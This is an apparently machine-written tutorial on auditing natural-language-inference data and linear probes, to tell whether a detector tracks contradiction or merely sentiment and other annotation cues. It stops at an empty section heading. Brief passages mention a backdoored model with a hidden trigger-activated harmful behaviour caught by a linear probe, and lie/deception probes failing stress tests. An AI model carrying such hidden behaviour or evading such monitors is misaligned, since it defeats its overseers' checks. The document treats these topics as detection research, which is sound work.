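# How to tell whether a language model detects a logical relation or only sentiment

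## What sentiment can be mistaken for

A contradiction detector is a program that checks whether two statements can both be true. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) suggested using these detectors to compare candidates' positions in political debates and to flag intelligence reports that need a second look. Some recent detectors use the numbers that a language model computes while processing the two statements to classify the pair as "contradiction" or "no contradiction".

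A detector of this kind can score very well on a test without detecting contradiction. Guests who disagree about a hotel room usually produce one pleasant sentence and one unpleasant one, so a program that responds only to the difference in tone will be right about them most of the time. It fails when tone and logic come apart, as they do in two of these four pairs:

| | Opposite sentiment | Same sentiment |
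|---|---|---|
| **Contradiction** | "The room was lovely." / "The room was dreadful." | "The room was delightfully warm all night." / "The room was delightfully cool all night." |
| **No contradiction** | "The room was lovely." / "The room was dreadfully expensive." | "The room was lovely." / "The room was delightfully cheap." |

Within each pair, both sentences describe the same room on the same night. The sentences about the expensive room don't contradict each other, because a lovely room can cost a dreadful amount, but their tones clash. Calling a room warm and calling it cool are both positive, yet the two sentences contradict each other because no room is both all night. A program that relies on tone gets these two pairs wrong and the other two right. Contradiction here is the *target relation*, the logical or conceptual relation that the detector should detect. The clash of tone is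 a *proxy*, a simpler property that tends to accompany the target relation in the data and that the detector responds to instead.

Sometimes designers choose the proxy openly. Tsytsarau, Palpanas and Denecke (2010), in *Scalable Discovery of Contradictions on the Web*, started from a sentiment score between −1 and 1 for every post on a topic, took the mean μ and the variance σ² of the scores, and defined the level of contradiction as

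C = ϑσ² / (ϑ + μ²) × W

where ϑ is a small constant (0.0005 in their experiments) and W is a weight that depends on the number of posts. C is high when the scores spread widely and average out near zero. Now score the pleasant sentences about the room +1 and the unpleasant ones −1, and ignore W, which is the same for every pair. The lovely room and the dreadful room give μ = 0, σ² = 1 and a ratio of 1. So do the lovely room and the dreadfully expensive one. The warm room and the cool room give σ² = 0, hence no contradiction at all. The measure did a decent job at its actual purpose, which was to find topics that people disagree about: among Slashdot posts on government control of the internet, it picked out three real disputes over a law. But nothing in the formula refers to what anybody asserted.

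### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, relates logically to another, the hypothesis. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines the three possible answers by truth values. The premise *entails* the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, and *contradicts* it if the hypothesis must then be false. The pair is *neutral* if the hypothesis could be either. "The room was lovely" contradicts "The room was dreadful" and is neutral towards any claim about the price.

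*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents the best-known NLI collection. Crowd workers read the caption of a photo and were asked to write three more: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The last example contradicts the original caption, although neither expresses positive or negative sentiment, and nor do the other two examples.

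Contradiction also needs a shared subject. Bowman and colleagues point out that a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same boat. If they describe different boats, the pair is neutral. They dealt with this by tying both sentences to the same photo. De Marneffe and colleagues also loosened the definition of contradiction. Under the strict definition, two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true, but De Marneffe and colleagues require only that both are extremely unlikely to be true together. The example of the warm and cool rooms needs this looser definition, because one guest could call a temperature warm that another calls cool.

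Contradictions with matching sentiment also occur in real text. When de Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictory pairs from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, the most common type, at 29%, was a mismatch of numbers. One example pairs a report of more than 50 civilians killed in an explosion with a count of 28 confirmed dead, and both are equally grim. Negation accounted for 17.6% of the collection, and opposite words such as "catalyst" and "deterrent" for 9.2%.

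### Sentiment, polarity and stance

"Positive" and "negative" have several meanings in this field, and a detector can follow any of them. *Sentiment*, also called valence, is how positive or negative a text is in evaluation or feeling. *Lexical polarity* is the charge of a single word, whatever the sentence does with it. *Grammatical polarity* is whether the sentence affirms or negates. A medical report can combine them in every way:

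| Sentence | Lexical polarity of the last word | Grammatical polarity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tumour is benign." | positive | affirms | positive |
| "The tumour is malignant." | negative | affirms | negative |
| "The tumour is not malignant." | negative | negates | positive |
| "The tumour is not benign." | positive | negates | negative |

"The tumour is benign" and "The tumour is not malignant" agree. A detector that reacts to the word "not", or to the contrast between "benign" and "malignant", will wrongly report a contradiction, while one that follows sentiment will get this pair right. Ruling out one of these proxies therefore doesn't rule out the others.

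A word's lexical polarity often differs from the sentiment it expresses in context. *Recognizing Contextual Polarity* (Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, 2009) tested a list of over 8,000 words, most of them marked as positive or negative, by assuming that each word kept its marked polarity wherever it occurred in a set of news texts. The assumption held for 48% of the occurrences. Most of the errors (76%) were positive or negative words in phrases that expressed no sentiment, as when a report says that the authorities condemned a school building. In another 11% of the errors, the context had reversed the word's polarity. A negated sentence can also express positive sentiment. The annotators marked "They have not succeeded, and will never succeed" as positive because the sentence goes on to say that the failed attempt was to break the will of a valiant people.

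Stance also differs from sentiment. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines it as how a person would answer a proposition, and gives the tweet "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is happy in tone but hostile to Trump. Jamadi Khiabani and Zubiaga (2024), in *Cross-Target Stance Detection*, give the reverse case, a sad tweet about Hillary Clinton's loss that shows support for her. Stance is a relation between a text and a target, so the same text can favour one target and oppose another. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, discuss a tweet insisting that pregnant women have rights too, which is in favour of the target "legalization of abortion" and against the target "pro-life movement". They had annotators label more than 4,000 tweets for both stance and sentiment, and found that sentiment helps to predict stance but is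 not enough on its own. Language models confuse the two, as cruder classifiers do. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports that they tend to wrongly answer "support" for positive texts and "against" for negative ones.

There is some reason to expect sentiment to be a proxy more often than other properties. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood asked people to rate concepts on scales such as kind to cruel. Millière (2024) recounts in *Language Models as Models of Language* that good to bad, strong to weak, and active to passive accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. If good to bad is one of the main dimensions of word meaning, many opposites will differ along it, and a classifier that looks for any difference between opposites is likely to find it. This doesn't show that any particular detector relies on sentiment.

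### Probes and their scores

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word, and these lists are its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the usual linear form:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

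Here h is the list of activations at one layer, for instance at the last word of the second sentence. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in W, then adds the results and a constant b. The function g turns the sum into a prediction, such as a probability of contradiction. To train the probe, a researcher runs many labelled pairs through the model, records h for each, and adjusts W and b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible, without changing the language model. The weights of a yes-or-no probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction each pair's activations lie.

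The researcher then tests the probe on pairs that were not in its training data. Accuracy is the share it classifies correctly. Another common score, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive item, here a contradiction, above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

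Either score depends on the test items as much as on the probe. For example, a detector might give a high value to any pair with opposite sentiment and a low value to any other pair. Its AUROC is 1 on just the lovely/dreadful and lovely/cheap pairs, and 0 on just the warm/cool and lovely/expensive pairs. With all four pairs, each of the two contradictions can be compared with each of the two non-contradictions. The contradiction gets the higher value in one comparison, the lower value in another and the same value in the other two. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.5. Testers therefore want a *crossed* test set, in which every relation occurs equally often with every pattern of sentiment.

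### Three claims behind a high score

Three claims each need their own kind of test: that information about contradiction can be read from the activations, that the probe reads this information and not a correlate of it, and that the model itself uses it. People tend to take a high probe score as proof of all three.

Testing for readability requires a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score means little without a baseline, because probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights. A high score shows that something that predicts the labels in this data is readable, but that something may be contradiction or the clash of tone.

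One might hope that a probe falls back on a correlate only when the real thing is hard to find. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this hope is false for max-margin classifiers, whose training puts the dividing line as far as possible from the nearest examples. A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the activations hold two clean values for each pair, one for contradiction and one for the clash of sentiment:

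- lovely/dreadful: (1, 1)
- warm/cool: (3, −1)
- lovely/cheap: (−1, −1)
- lovely/expensive: (−3, 1)

A probe that uses only the contradiction value sorts all four pairs correctly, and its nearest examples lie at a distance of 1 from the dividing line. A probe that weights contradiction and sentiment equally also sorts them correctly, but its nearest examples lie farther away, at √2 (about 1.41). Max-margin training therefore produces the second probe, and its accuracy on these pairs doesn't reveal that it relies partly on sentiment. A new, weaker contradiction between two pleasant sentences, at (1, −1), lands exactly on the line, and an even weaker one with the same sentiment value falls on the wrong side.

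The proof requires the correlate to agree with the labels only among the examples nearest the dividing line. It shows that the correlate gets some weight, but the amount depends on the data. Kumar and colleagues mention NLI as a natural setting for the problem because negation may be correlated with the contradiction label.

Data in which the target relation and a suspected correlate disagree can show which of them a probe detects. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran eight published linear probes for truth, lies or deception on three such data sets, and every probe failed on at least one. Weaker evidence comes from *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), whose linear probe detects statements that conflict with a source text. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.97 and 0.99 on two news collections.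 It fell to 0.75 on a collection whose contradictions are mostly logical, with few obvious clues in the wording, though it still beat simple word overlap, which scored 0.66. Reliance on wording in the news data would explain the drop, but the collections may also differ in other ways. Sentiment probes can also rely on a correlate. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced one back to the model features behind it and found that the most informative feature fired almost identically on positive and negative texts, apparently because it detects the kind of text and not its sentiment.

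A probe's score cannot show whether the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Researchers can test for use by removing the information from the activations, or copying it in from another text, and seeing whether the output changes. The results of such experiments vary. Belinkov describes one in which adjusting activations with the help of a probe improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement, and another in which removing properties that probes could read well did not always hurt the model's performance much.

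Someone who only wants an alarm doesn't need proof that the model uses what the detector picks up. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off, where a simple linear detector identified the triggered inputs with an AUROC of over 99%. But correlates still matter for an alarm, because one that held in the test data may be absent when the alarm is needed.

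We can design such tests without agreeing on whether a detector that passes them "understands" contradiction. A working criterion is that the detector's answer should change when the logical relation changes and stay the same when only the sentiment changes. For example, "The room was lovely" contradicts "The room was dreadful". If "dreadful" is replaced with "dreadfully expensive", the contradiction disappears but the clash of tone remains, so the answer should change. If "dreadfully expensive" is then replaced with "delightfully cheap", the clash of tone disappears too, but there is still no contradiction, so the answer should stay the same. A test needs both requirements, because a detector that always answers "no contradiction" meets the second, and one that changes its answer whenever the wording changes meets the first. A detector can also meet both for sentences about hotel rooms and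 fail them for sentences about tumours, where contradictions depend more on the word "not".

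## Finding what the labels give away

The first step, before training a probe, is to measure how well a program can predict the data set's labels without access to the relation between the two sentences in each pair. If a program given only the second sentence gets most of the labels right, a high score on that data is weak evidence that a detector compares the sentences.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the basic procedure: choose a part of the input, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new classifier from scratch on what remains, and test it. An audit for sentiment needs a little more:

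1. Train a classifier on one sentence of each pair. In NLI this is usually the hypothesis, and the result is a *hypothesis-only baseline*. Then do the same with the premise.
2. Train another classifier on sentiment scores alone. Give it the score of each sentence and also the absolute difference between the two.
3. List the words most closely associated with each label.
4. Compare each accuracy with that of a program that always gives the commonest label.

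The absolute difference in step 2 is easy to forget, but without it as a third input, a linear classifier would miss a clash of tone even in data where the clash predicts every label. Such a classifier adds up weighted scores, and no weighted sum of two scores is high for both (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) but low for both (+1, +1) and (−1, −1).

Step 4 needs to allow for chance. With three equally common labels and about 10,000 test pairs, one standard error is roughly half a percentage point. With 300 pairs it is 2.7 points, so a small test set can hide a real cue or suggest one that isn't there.

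### What crowd workers left behind

Two groups ran this kind of audit on SNLI, which crowd workers wrote from photo captions, and on MultiNLI, a later collection that adds sources such as fiction, letters and telephone calls. Always choosing the most common label is right about 35% of the time on either collection. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018) gave the hypotheses to an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only which words and two-word sequences occur. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018) used a neural network that also uses word order, and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI.

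The word lists suggest how the workers went about their task:

| Label | Typical words in SNLI hypotheses | What the workers probably did |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, animal, instrument, least | replaced a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | added a plausible detail that the caption doesn't mention |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | denied the caption, or wrote something incompatible with most captions |

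Negation words mark contradiction because denying a caption is a quick way to write something definitely false about it. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she is not taking money for any of them. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" contradicts the many pictures of dogs. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions also primed the workers, since the sample answers contained "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause ("to catch a stick"), each of which turned out to be typical of the label it illustrated. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments.

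These items are labeled correctly. The hypothesis that the woman isn't taking money does contradict the caption. The problem is only that words like "no" appear more often in contradictions than under the other labels, and deleting items doesn't easily fix that. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues therefore think it is better to balance such words across the labels.

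"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" also splits the SNLI test set into pairs that its hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The paper concludes that the models rely heavily on the cues. That seems fair, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons. The model must also have drawn a lot from the premise to score 72.7% on pairs where the hypothesis misleads a classifier.

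A high hypothesis-only score can also come from knowledge of the world rather than a quirk of the data set. Poliak and colleagues tested ten data sets using only the hypothesis, and on six they did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of the six, which asks about properties of the participants in an event, they scored 86.6%, above the best published result using both sentences (80.6%). But anyone can guess from the hypothesis alone that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. A test made of such items still doesn't measure whether a program relates two sentences.

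### How much one word is worth

To rank the words, Gururangan and colleagues used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The fraction compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. It equals p(label | word) / p(label), the factor by which seeing the word multiplies the label's probability. Its base-2 logarithm is measured in bits. A value of 0 means no association, and 1 means the word doubles the label's probability.

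Rare words can have a high PMI by chance. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, gets the highest possible value, log₂ 3 or 1.58 bits. To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. The word's counts for the three labels then become 101, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to about 0.01 bits.

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, counted the SNLI pairs that contain "no", "not" or "n't". Of these pairs, 58.4% are contradictions, against 33.3% of all pairs, so the PMI is log₂(0.584 / 0.333), or about 0.8 bits. This is a strong cue. But only 3.3% of the contradictions contain a negation, and from these figures we can work out how common negation is in the whole collection:

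p(negation) = 0.033 × 0.333 / 0.584 ≈ 0.019

A program that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds a negation and otherwise guesses at random therefore improves on chance accuracy by 0.019 × (58.4 − 33.3), or about half a percentage point. Answering "entailment" for all the other pairs raises the gain to only 0.7 points. Averaged over all pairs, knowing whether a pair contains a negation provides about 0.004 of the 1.58 bits needed to determine the label.

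A hypothesis-only classifier gets from 33% to 67% by adding up many cues of this kind. Suppose a hypothesis contains three words, each of which independently doubles the odds of contradiction. The odds start at 1 to 2 and end at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, although one such word alone would raise the probability only to 50%. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) shows this effect on SNLI. A simple classifier that could see only the ten most informative words barely beat always guessing the most common label, while the same classifier with all words reached 64%. Someone who checked SNLI only for the word "not" would find a half-point gain in accuracy, when all the words together give a gain of about thirty points.

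### Data written by language models

Researchers now often have a language model write their test pairs, which is cheaper than hiring crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and a third of the SNLI training captions. They then fine-tuned the language model BERT as a hypothesis-only classifier on each model's output. These classifiers scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% for the same kind trained on the human-written SNLI, and ten words were enough to score more than 60%.

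The models reproduced the workers' habits in exaggerated form. A classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new human ones. To write a contradiction, GPT-4 very often described people in a swimming pool. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in its 133,629 training pairs, and 92% of the time the label is contradiction. By the calculation above, this word alone adds about 7 points of accuracy, some fifteen times as much as all the negations in SNLI.

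Those models date from 2023, and better instructions help. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write pairs about Southeast Asian culture under rules meant to prevent the known cues. The model was not allowed to form a contradiction just by adding "not", and the hypotheses for each premise could differ in length by at most four words. They then had it rewrite any pair that either a word-based classifier or an existing NLI model labelled correctly. Only 2% of the 23,712 pairs passed both checks in the first round.

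Chomphooyod and colleagues' hypothesis-only check gave F1 scores of 21% to 29%, which they took to be below chance and therefore a sign of robustness. The check is weaker than it looks because they prompted two general-purpose models with the hypotheses instead of training a classifier on them, so the models had no chance to learn the patterns in this data set. Without a premise, the sensible answer is "neutral", and a program that always answers "neutral" on balanced labels gets an average F1 of 17%. A crude rule based on how many words the premise and hypothesis share scored 54% on the main part of the collection.

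### Sentiment as a cue to stance

Unlike negation in SNLI, which is a strong but rare cue, sentiment is a weak cue that appears in almost every tweet. Mohammad and colleagues labelled tweets about five targets for both stance and sentiment. The dataset is known as the SemEval stance data, after the competition that used it. About 25% of the tweets are in favour of their target and 49% are against it, while 32% are positive in sentiment and 61% are negative.

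People who support something on Twitter mostly do so in negative language. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2020) reports that about 56% of the favourable tweets are negative and 35% positive. One of the negative tweets calls climate change the world's biggest terror threat, which counts as support for the target "climate change is a real concern". *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2019) found that tweets both hostile and negative make up just under 33% of the whole set, which is about two-thirds of the hostile tweets. Tweets both favourable and positive make up about 9% of the set.

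We can use these shares to estimate how well sentiment predicts stance. About 28% of positive tweets are labelled "favour", compared with 25% of all tweets, which gives a PMI of 0.15 bits. The PMI between negative sentiment and "against" is 0.13 bits. A classifier that answers "favour" for positive tweets, "against" for negative ones and "neither" for the rest is right on the roughly 9% of tweets that are positive and in favour, the 33% that are negative and against, and at most the 7% that are neither positive nor negative. Its accuracy is therefore at most about 49%, which is the same as always answering "against".

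Aldayel and Magdy also found a weak association between stance and sentiment, with a Cramér's V of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. They took this as strong evidence that the two are independent, but the association is too strong to be explained by chance. For 4,063 tweets and three labels on each side, a V of 0.12 corresponds to a chi-squared value of about 117. If the labels were unrelated, chi-squared would exceed 9.5 only one time in twenty.

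It is also much stronger within some targets than the pooled figure suggests. Mohammad and colleagues estimated how far sentiment alone could go under ideal conditions. They used the human sentiment labels, and for each target they chose whichever assignment scored better, positive to "favour" and negative to "against" or the reverse. The score is the F1 for "favour" and "against", averaged and put on a scale of 0 to 100:

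| Target | Always the commonest stance | Sentiment only |
|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 42.1 | 65.8 |
| Hillary Clinton | 36.8 | 62.2 |
| Feminist movement | 39.1 | 61.7 |
| Legalization of abortion | 40.3 | 41.3 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 42.1 | 34.3 |
| Average over targets | 40.1 | 53.1 |

For atheism, the better assignment must have been the reverse one, which counts positive sentiment as opposition. In the test set, 59% of the tweets on atheism are positive but only 15% favour it, so the usual assignment could not have scored above about 52. Many of the positive tweets presumably praise God. Sentiment is also a useful cue for the tweets about Hillary Clinton, but in the opposite direction, so pooling the two topics partly cancels the effect. An audit for sentiment should therefore cover each topic separately as well as the whole set.

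Sentiment also helps only when the writer's opinion is about the target itself. The sentiment-only score is 61.0 on those tweets but 30.0 on tweets that express an opinion about something else, hardly better than always guessing the most common stance (28.6). A classifier trained on word and letter sequences averaged 58.0, which was better than perfect knowledge of sentiment, and adding features from sentiment dictionaries lowered its average to 56.4. A detector that beats the sentiment-only score may therefore still be relying on some other property of the wording.

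### Cues from the way a label was made

Examples of some labels are hard to collect, so researchers construct them. Fact verification, where a program compares a claim with some evidence, has a label "not enough information" that corresponds to "neutral" in NLI. To create examples for this label, researchers can leave the evidence field empty, insert an unrelated passage, or find a passage on the right subject that doesn't settle the claim. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained the same models on different versions of the label and tested each model on all of them.

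Models trained only on a fixed placeholder scored an F1 of 1.000 on new placeholders and 0.000 on related but insufficient evidence. The result was the same for three models, each trained from five random starting points. Training on unrelated passages helped little more. A model trained that way recognised 22% of 54 examples that human annotators had confirmed as insufficient, against 92% for a model trained on a mixture of all five constructions. Training on placeholders also harmed Qwen2.5-7B, which is larger than these classifiers and generates text. Its score on related but insufficient evidence fell from 0.79 before the training to 0.05 after it.

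A contradiction detector can learn to recognise a change of subject instead of a contradiction if its neutral pairs are randomly matched sentences. Qiu and colleagues recommend recording how each example was constructed and reporting a separate score for each method.

*Position* can also be a cue. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks for identifying which step of an AI agent's work caused it to fail. In one of them, replaying the work confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. For the remaining failures, the label follows a convention and usually marks the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step scores very well without analyzing the failure. On the confirmed failures alone, even the best position-based rule performs close to chance.

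### Training around a known cue

If researchers find a cue in the audit but new data are too expensive, they can try to stop a classifier from learning it. In *product-of-experts* training, they multiply the main classifier's probabilities by those of a hypothesis-only classifier, and adjust the main classifier until the product fits the labels. When the hypothesis-only classifier already gives the correct label a high probability, training changes the main classifier little. After training, they use the main classifier alone.

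Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, applied a simpler relative of this method to SNLI. Each training pair gets the weight

w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

where c is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only classifier gives to any label and ε is a small constant. A pair on which that classifier is certain counts about a fifth as much as one on which it is evenly split between the three labels. Accuracy hardly changed, at 89.1% against 89.3% for ordinary training, and agreement with the hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

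Whether that fall is an improvement depends on the accuracy of the hypothesis-only classifier, which Mathew gives as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in another. A flawless classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only classifier exactly as often as the hypothesis-only classifier is right. If 45.8% is correct, ordinary training left about 4 points of excess agreement, and the new weights removed all of it. If 57.7% is correct, there was no excess to remove. Either way, the reweighted model still had trouble with negation in separate tests.

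### What a clean audit can miss

An audit can only find cues visible in the part of the data it covers. Suppose every contradiction in a set of hotel reviews combines a pleasant and an unpleasant sentence, in either order, and all other pairs match in tone. If each sentence is pleasant half the time under both labels, neither sentence alone predicts the label, so both one-sentence baselines score 50%, while a program that compares the tones is right every time.

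Feng and colleagues built a data set in which a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis together determined the label, but neither did alone. A classifier given only one sentence has to guess, while one given both can reach 100% from the code words alone. They then looked for similar cues in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, so that one word solved about 15% of the pairs that had seemed free of cues. In one pair, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis described a young boy crying. Children in front of cameras are usually smiling in these captions, so the classifier correctly answered "contradiction".

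Simple counts can reveal some of the cues that depend on both sentences. Dasgupta and colleagues found that 61.2% of SNLI pairs with opposite words, one in each sentence, are contradictions, compared with only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs that share the most words. Step 2 of the audit checks whether a clash of tone is also a cue. But nobody can list every cue in advance, and *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data, warns against treating near-chance accuracy on part of the input as a guarantee that the data has no cues.

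Low accuracy may also come from a weak classifier. Hypothesis-only accuracy on SNLI is 64% with single words, 67% with word pairs added and 72% with BERT, while Mathew's small model reached 58% at most. Anyone reporting that a data set is clean should use a classifier at least as capable as the detector they plan to test.

An audit can find a cue that the detector does not use. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this point about models that judge where an agent went wrong, and tests whether they use a cue by moving it within the same record while leaving the error in place. For NLI, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with raising the question of whether models that see both sentences ignore the premise. Sometimes a model does follow the cue. Dasgupta and colleagues gave an SNLI-trained model pairs such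 as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is not more cheerful than the woman". The first sentence entails the second, but the model tended to call such pairs contradictions because of the "not". On a balanced set of these pairs it scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels.

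## Building test items in which sentiment and the relation disagree

We can test whether a detector relies on sentiment by giving it *conflict items*, pairs for which sentiment and the target relation lead to different answers. Examples are the warm and cool hotel rooms and the lovely room that was dreadfully expensive. The remaining pairs are *agreeing items*, in which the tones clash if there is a contradiction and match if there isn't.

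### What 400 pairs can show

Suppose we have 400 pairs, half of them contradictions, and can choose how often sentiment agrees with the relation:

| | Agrees in 80% | Agrees in 50% | Agrees in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, opposite sentiment | 160 | 100 | 40 |
| Contradiction, same sentiment | 40 | 100 | 160 |
| No contradiction, opposite sentiment | 40 | 100 | 160 |
| No contradiction, same sentiment | 160 | 100 | 40 |
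| **Score of a pure sentiment detector** | **80%** | **50%** | **20%** |
| **Score of a perfect contradiction detector** | **100%** | **100%** | **100%** |

A pure sentiment detector answers "contradiction" whenever the tones clash, so it gets only the first and fourth rows right, which is 320, 200 or 80 pairs depending on the mix. The middle column is a crossed test set.

Most real detectors fall somewhere between these two extremes. If *s* is the share of agreeing items, *a* the accuracy on them and *c* the accuracy on conflict items, then

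overall accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × c

A detector that is right on 90% of both agreeing and conflict items scores 90% on the first set. So does one that gets every agreeing item right but only half of the conflict items, since 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. On the balanced set, the first detector still scores 90% and the second drops to 75%. But a detector whose mistakes are unrelated to sentiment could also score 75% on the balanced set. Its accuracy on conflict items would be 75%, compared with 50% for the detector that relies on sentiment.

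The gap *a* − *c* can be read as the share of pairs on which a detector follows sentiment. Suppose that share is *q* and the detector judges the relation correctly on the rest. Then *a* is 1, *c* is 1 − *q*, and the gap is *q*. If it guesses on the rest instead, both accuracies fall by the same amount and the gap is still *q*. A gap of zero doesn't show that a detector is good, because one that always answers "no contradiction" scores 50% on both kinds of item. Testers should therefore report all four cells.

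Test sets also need enough conflict items. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points on the first set, which has only 80 conflict items, and 3.5 points on the balanced set, which has 200.

If the detector gives scores rather than yes-or-no answers, testers can use a *stratified* AUROC, which compares each contradiction only with non-contradictions that have the same sentiment pattern and then averages over the patterns. A detector that responds only to sentiment gives tied scores in every comparison, so its stratified AUROC is 0.5.

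### Writing the four cells

The procedure for making a crossed set has five steps:

1. Choose the proxy, usually one that the audit found. One proxy with two values gives four cells. Adding a second, such as the presence of "not", gives eight.
2. Write a sentence for every cell from the same anchor sentence, so that the cells don't differ in subject or style.
3. Match length and word overlap between the labels.
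4. Have people judge the relation and the sentiment separately.
5. Measure whether the matching worked, and rewrite the items if it didn't.

Here are two anchors, "The room was delightfully warm all night" and "The room was delightfully quiet all night", with the same four second sentences:

| Second sentence | Sentiment | With the warm room | With the quiet room |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The room was miserably cold all night." | opposite | contradiction | no contradiction |
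| "The room was wonderfully cool all night." | same | contradiction | no contradiction |
| "The room was miserably noisy all night." | opposite | no contradiction | contradiction |
| "The room was wonderfully lively all night." | same | no contradiction | contradiction |

Each of the four cells contains two of the eight pairs, and every sentence has seven words. Every pair has a *Jaccard index* of 5/9, or 0.56. This index, the usual measure of overlap, is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Each second sentence appears once in a contradictory pair and once in a pair that isn't contradictory, so a classifier that sees only one sentence can do no better than guess.

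A detector could still score 100% on these pairs by checking whether both sentences are about the same quality (temperature or noise), because they are in all of the contradictions and none of the other pairs. To fix this, we would have to add compatible sentences about the same quality, such as "wonderfully toasty" or "miserably stuffy" for the warm room.

For step 4, *Not another Negation Benchmark* gives three useful tests for telling entailment from neutral. The hypothesis counts as entailed only if it is impossible to assert the premise and deny the hypothesis, odd to assert the premise and doubt the hypothesis, and redundant to add the hypothesis after the premise with "in fact". By these tests, "She didn't promise to help him" doesn't entail "She promised not to help him", because she may have promised nothing. Two annotators using them reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance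 agreement and 1 is perfect. People who didn't label the relations should rate the sentiment, one sentence at a time, so that noticing a contradiction doesn't influence their ratings.

The same test suite also has similar premise-hypothesis similarity across labels. The average, measured with a model, was 0.96 for both contradictions and entailments and 0.95 for neutral pairs, so similarity is almost no help in predicting the label.

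Step 5 matters because careful writers miss imbalances. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) wrote a first set by hand to separate meaning from wording, but average overlap still differed between the labels, at 0.72 against 0.52. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times to see how often chance produces such a difference, gave p = 0.014. A second set, with overlap matched for each anchor, passed with p between 0.108 and 0.980. But in a small set, a high p-value can mean that there are too few items to detect an imbalance, so testers should also report the size of the difference.

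If researchers also train a probe on crossed items, they should keep all variants of an anchor together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the probe can be tested on anchors it already learned about in training.

### Editing existing items

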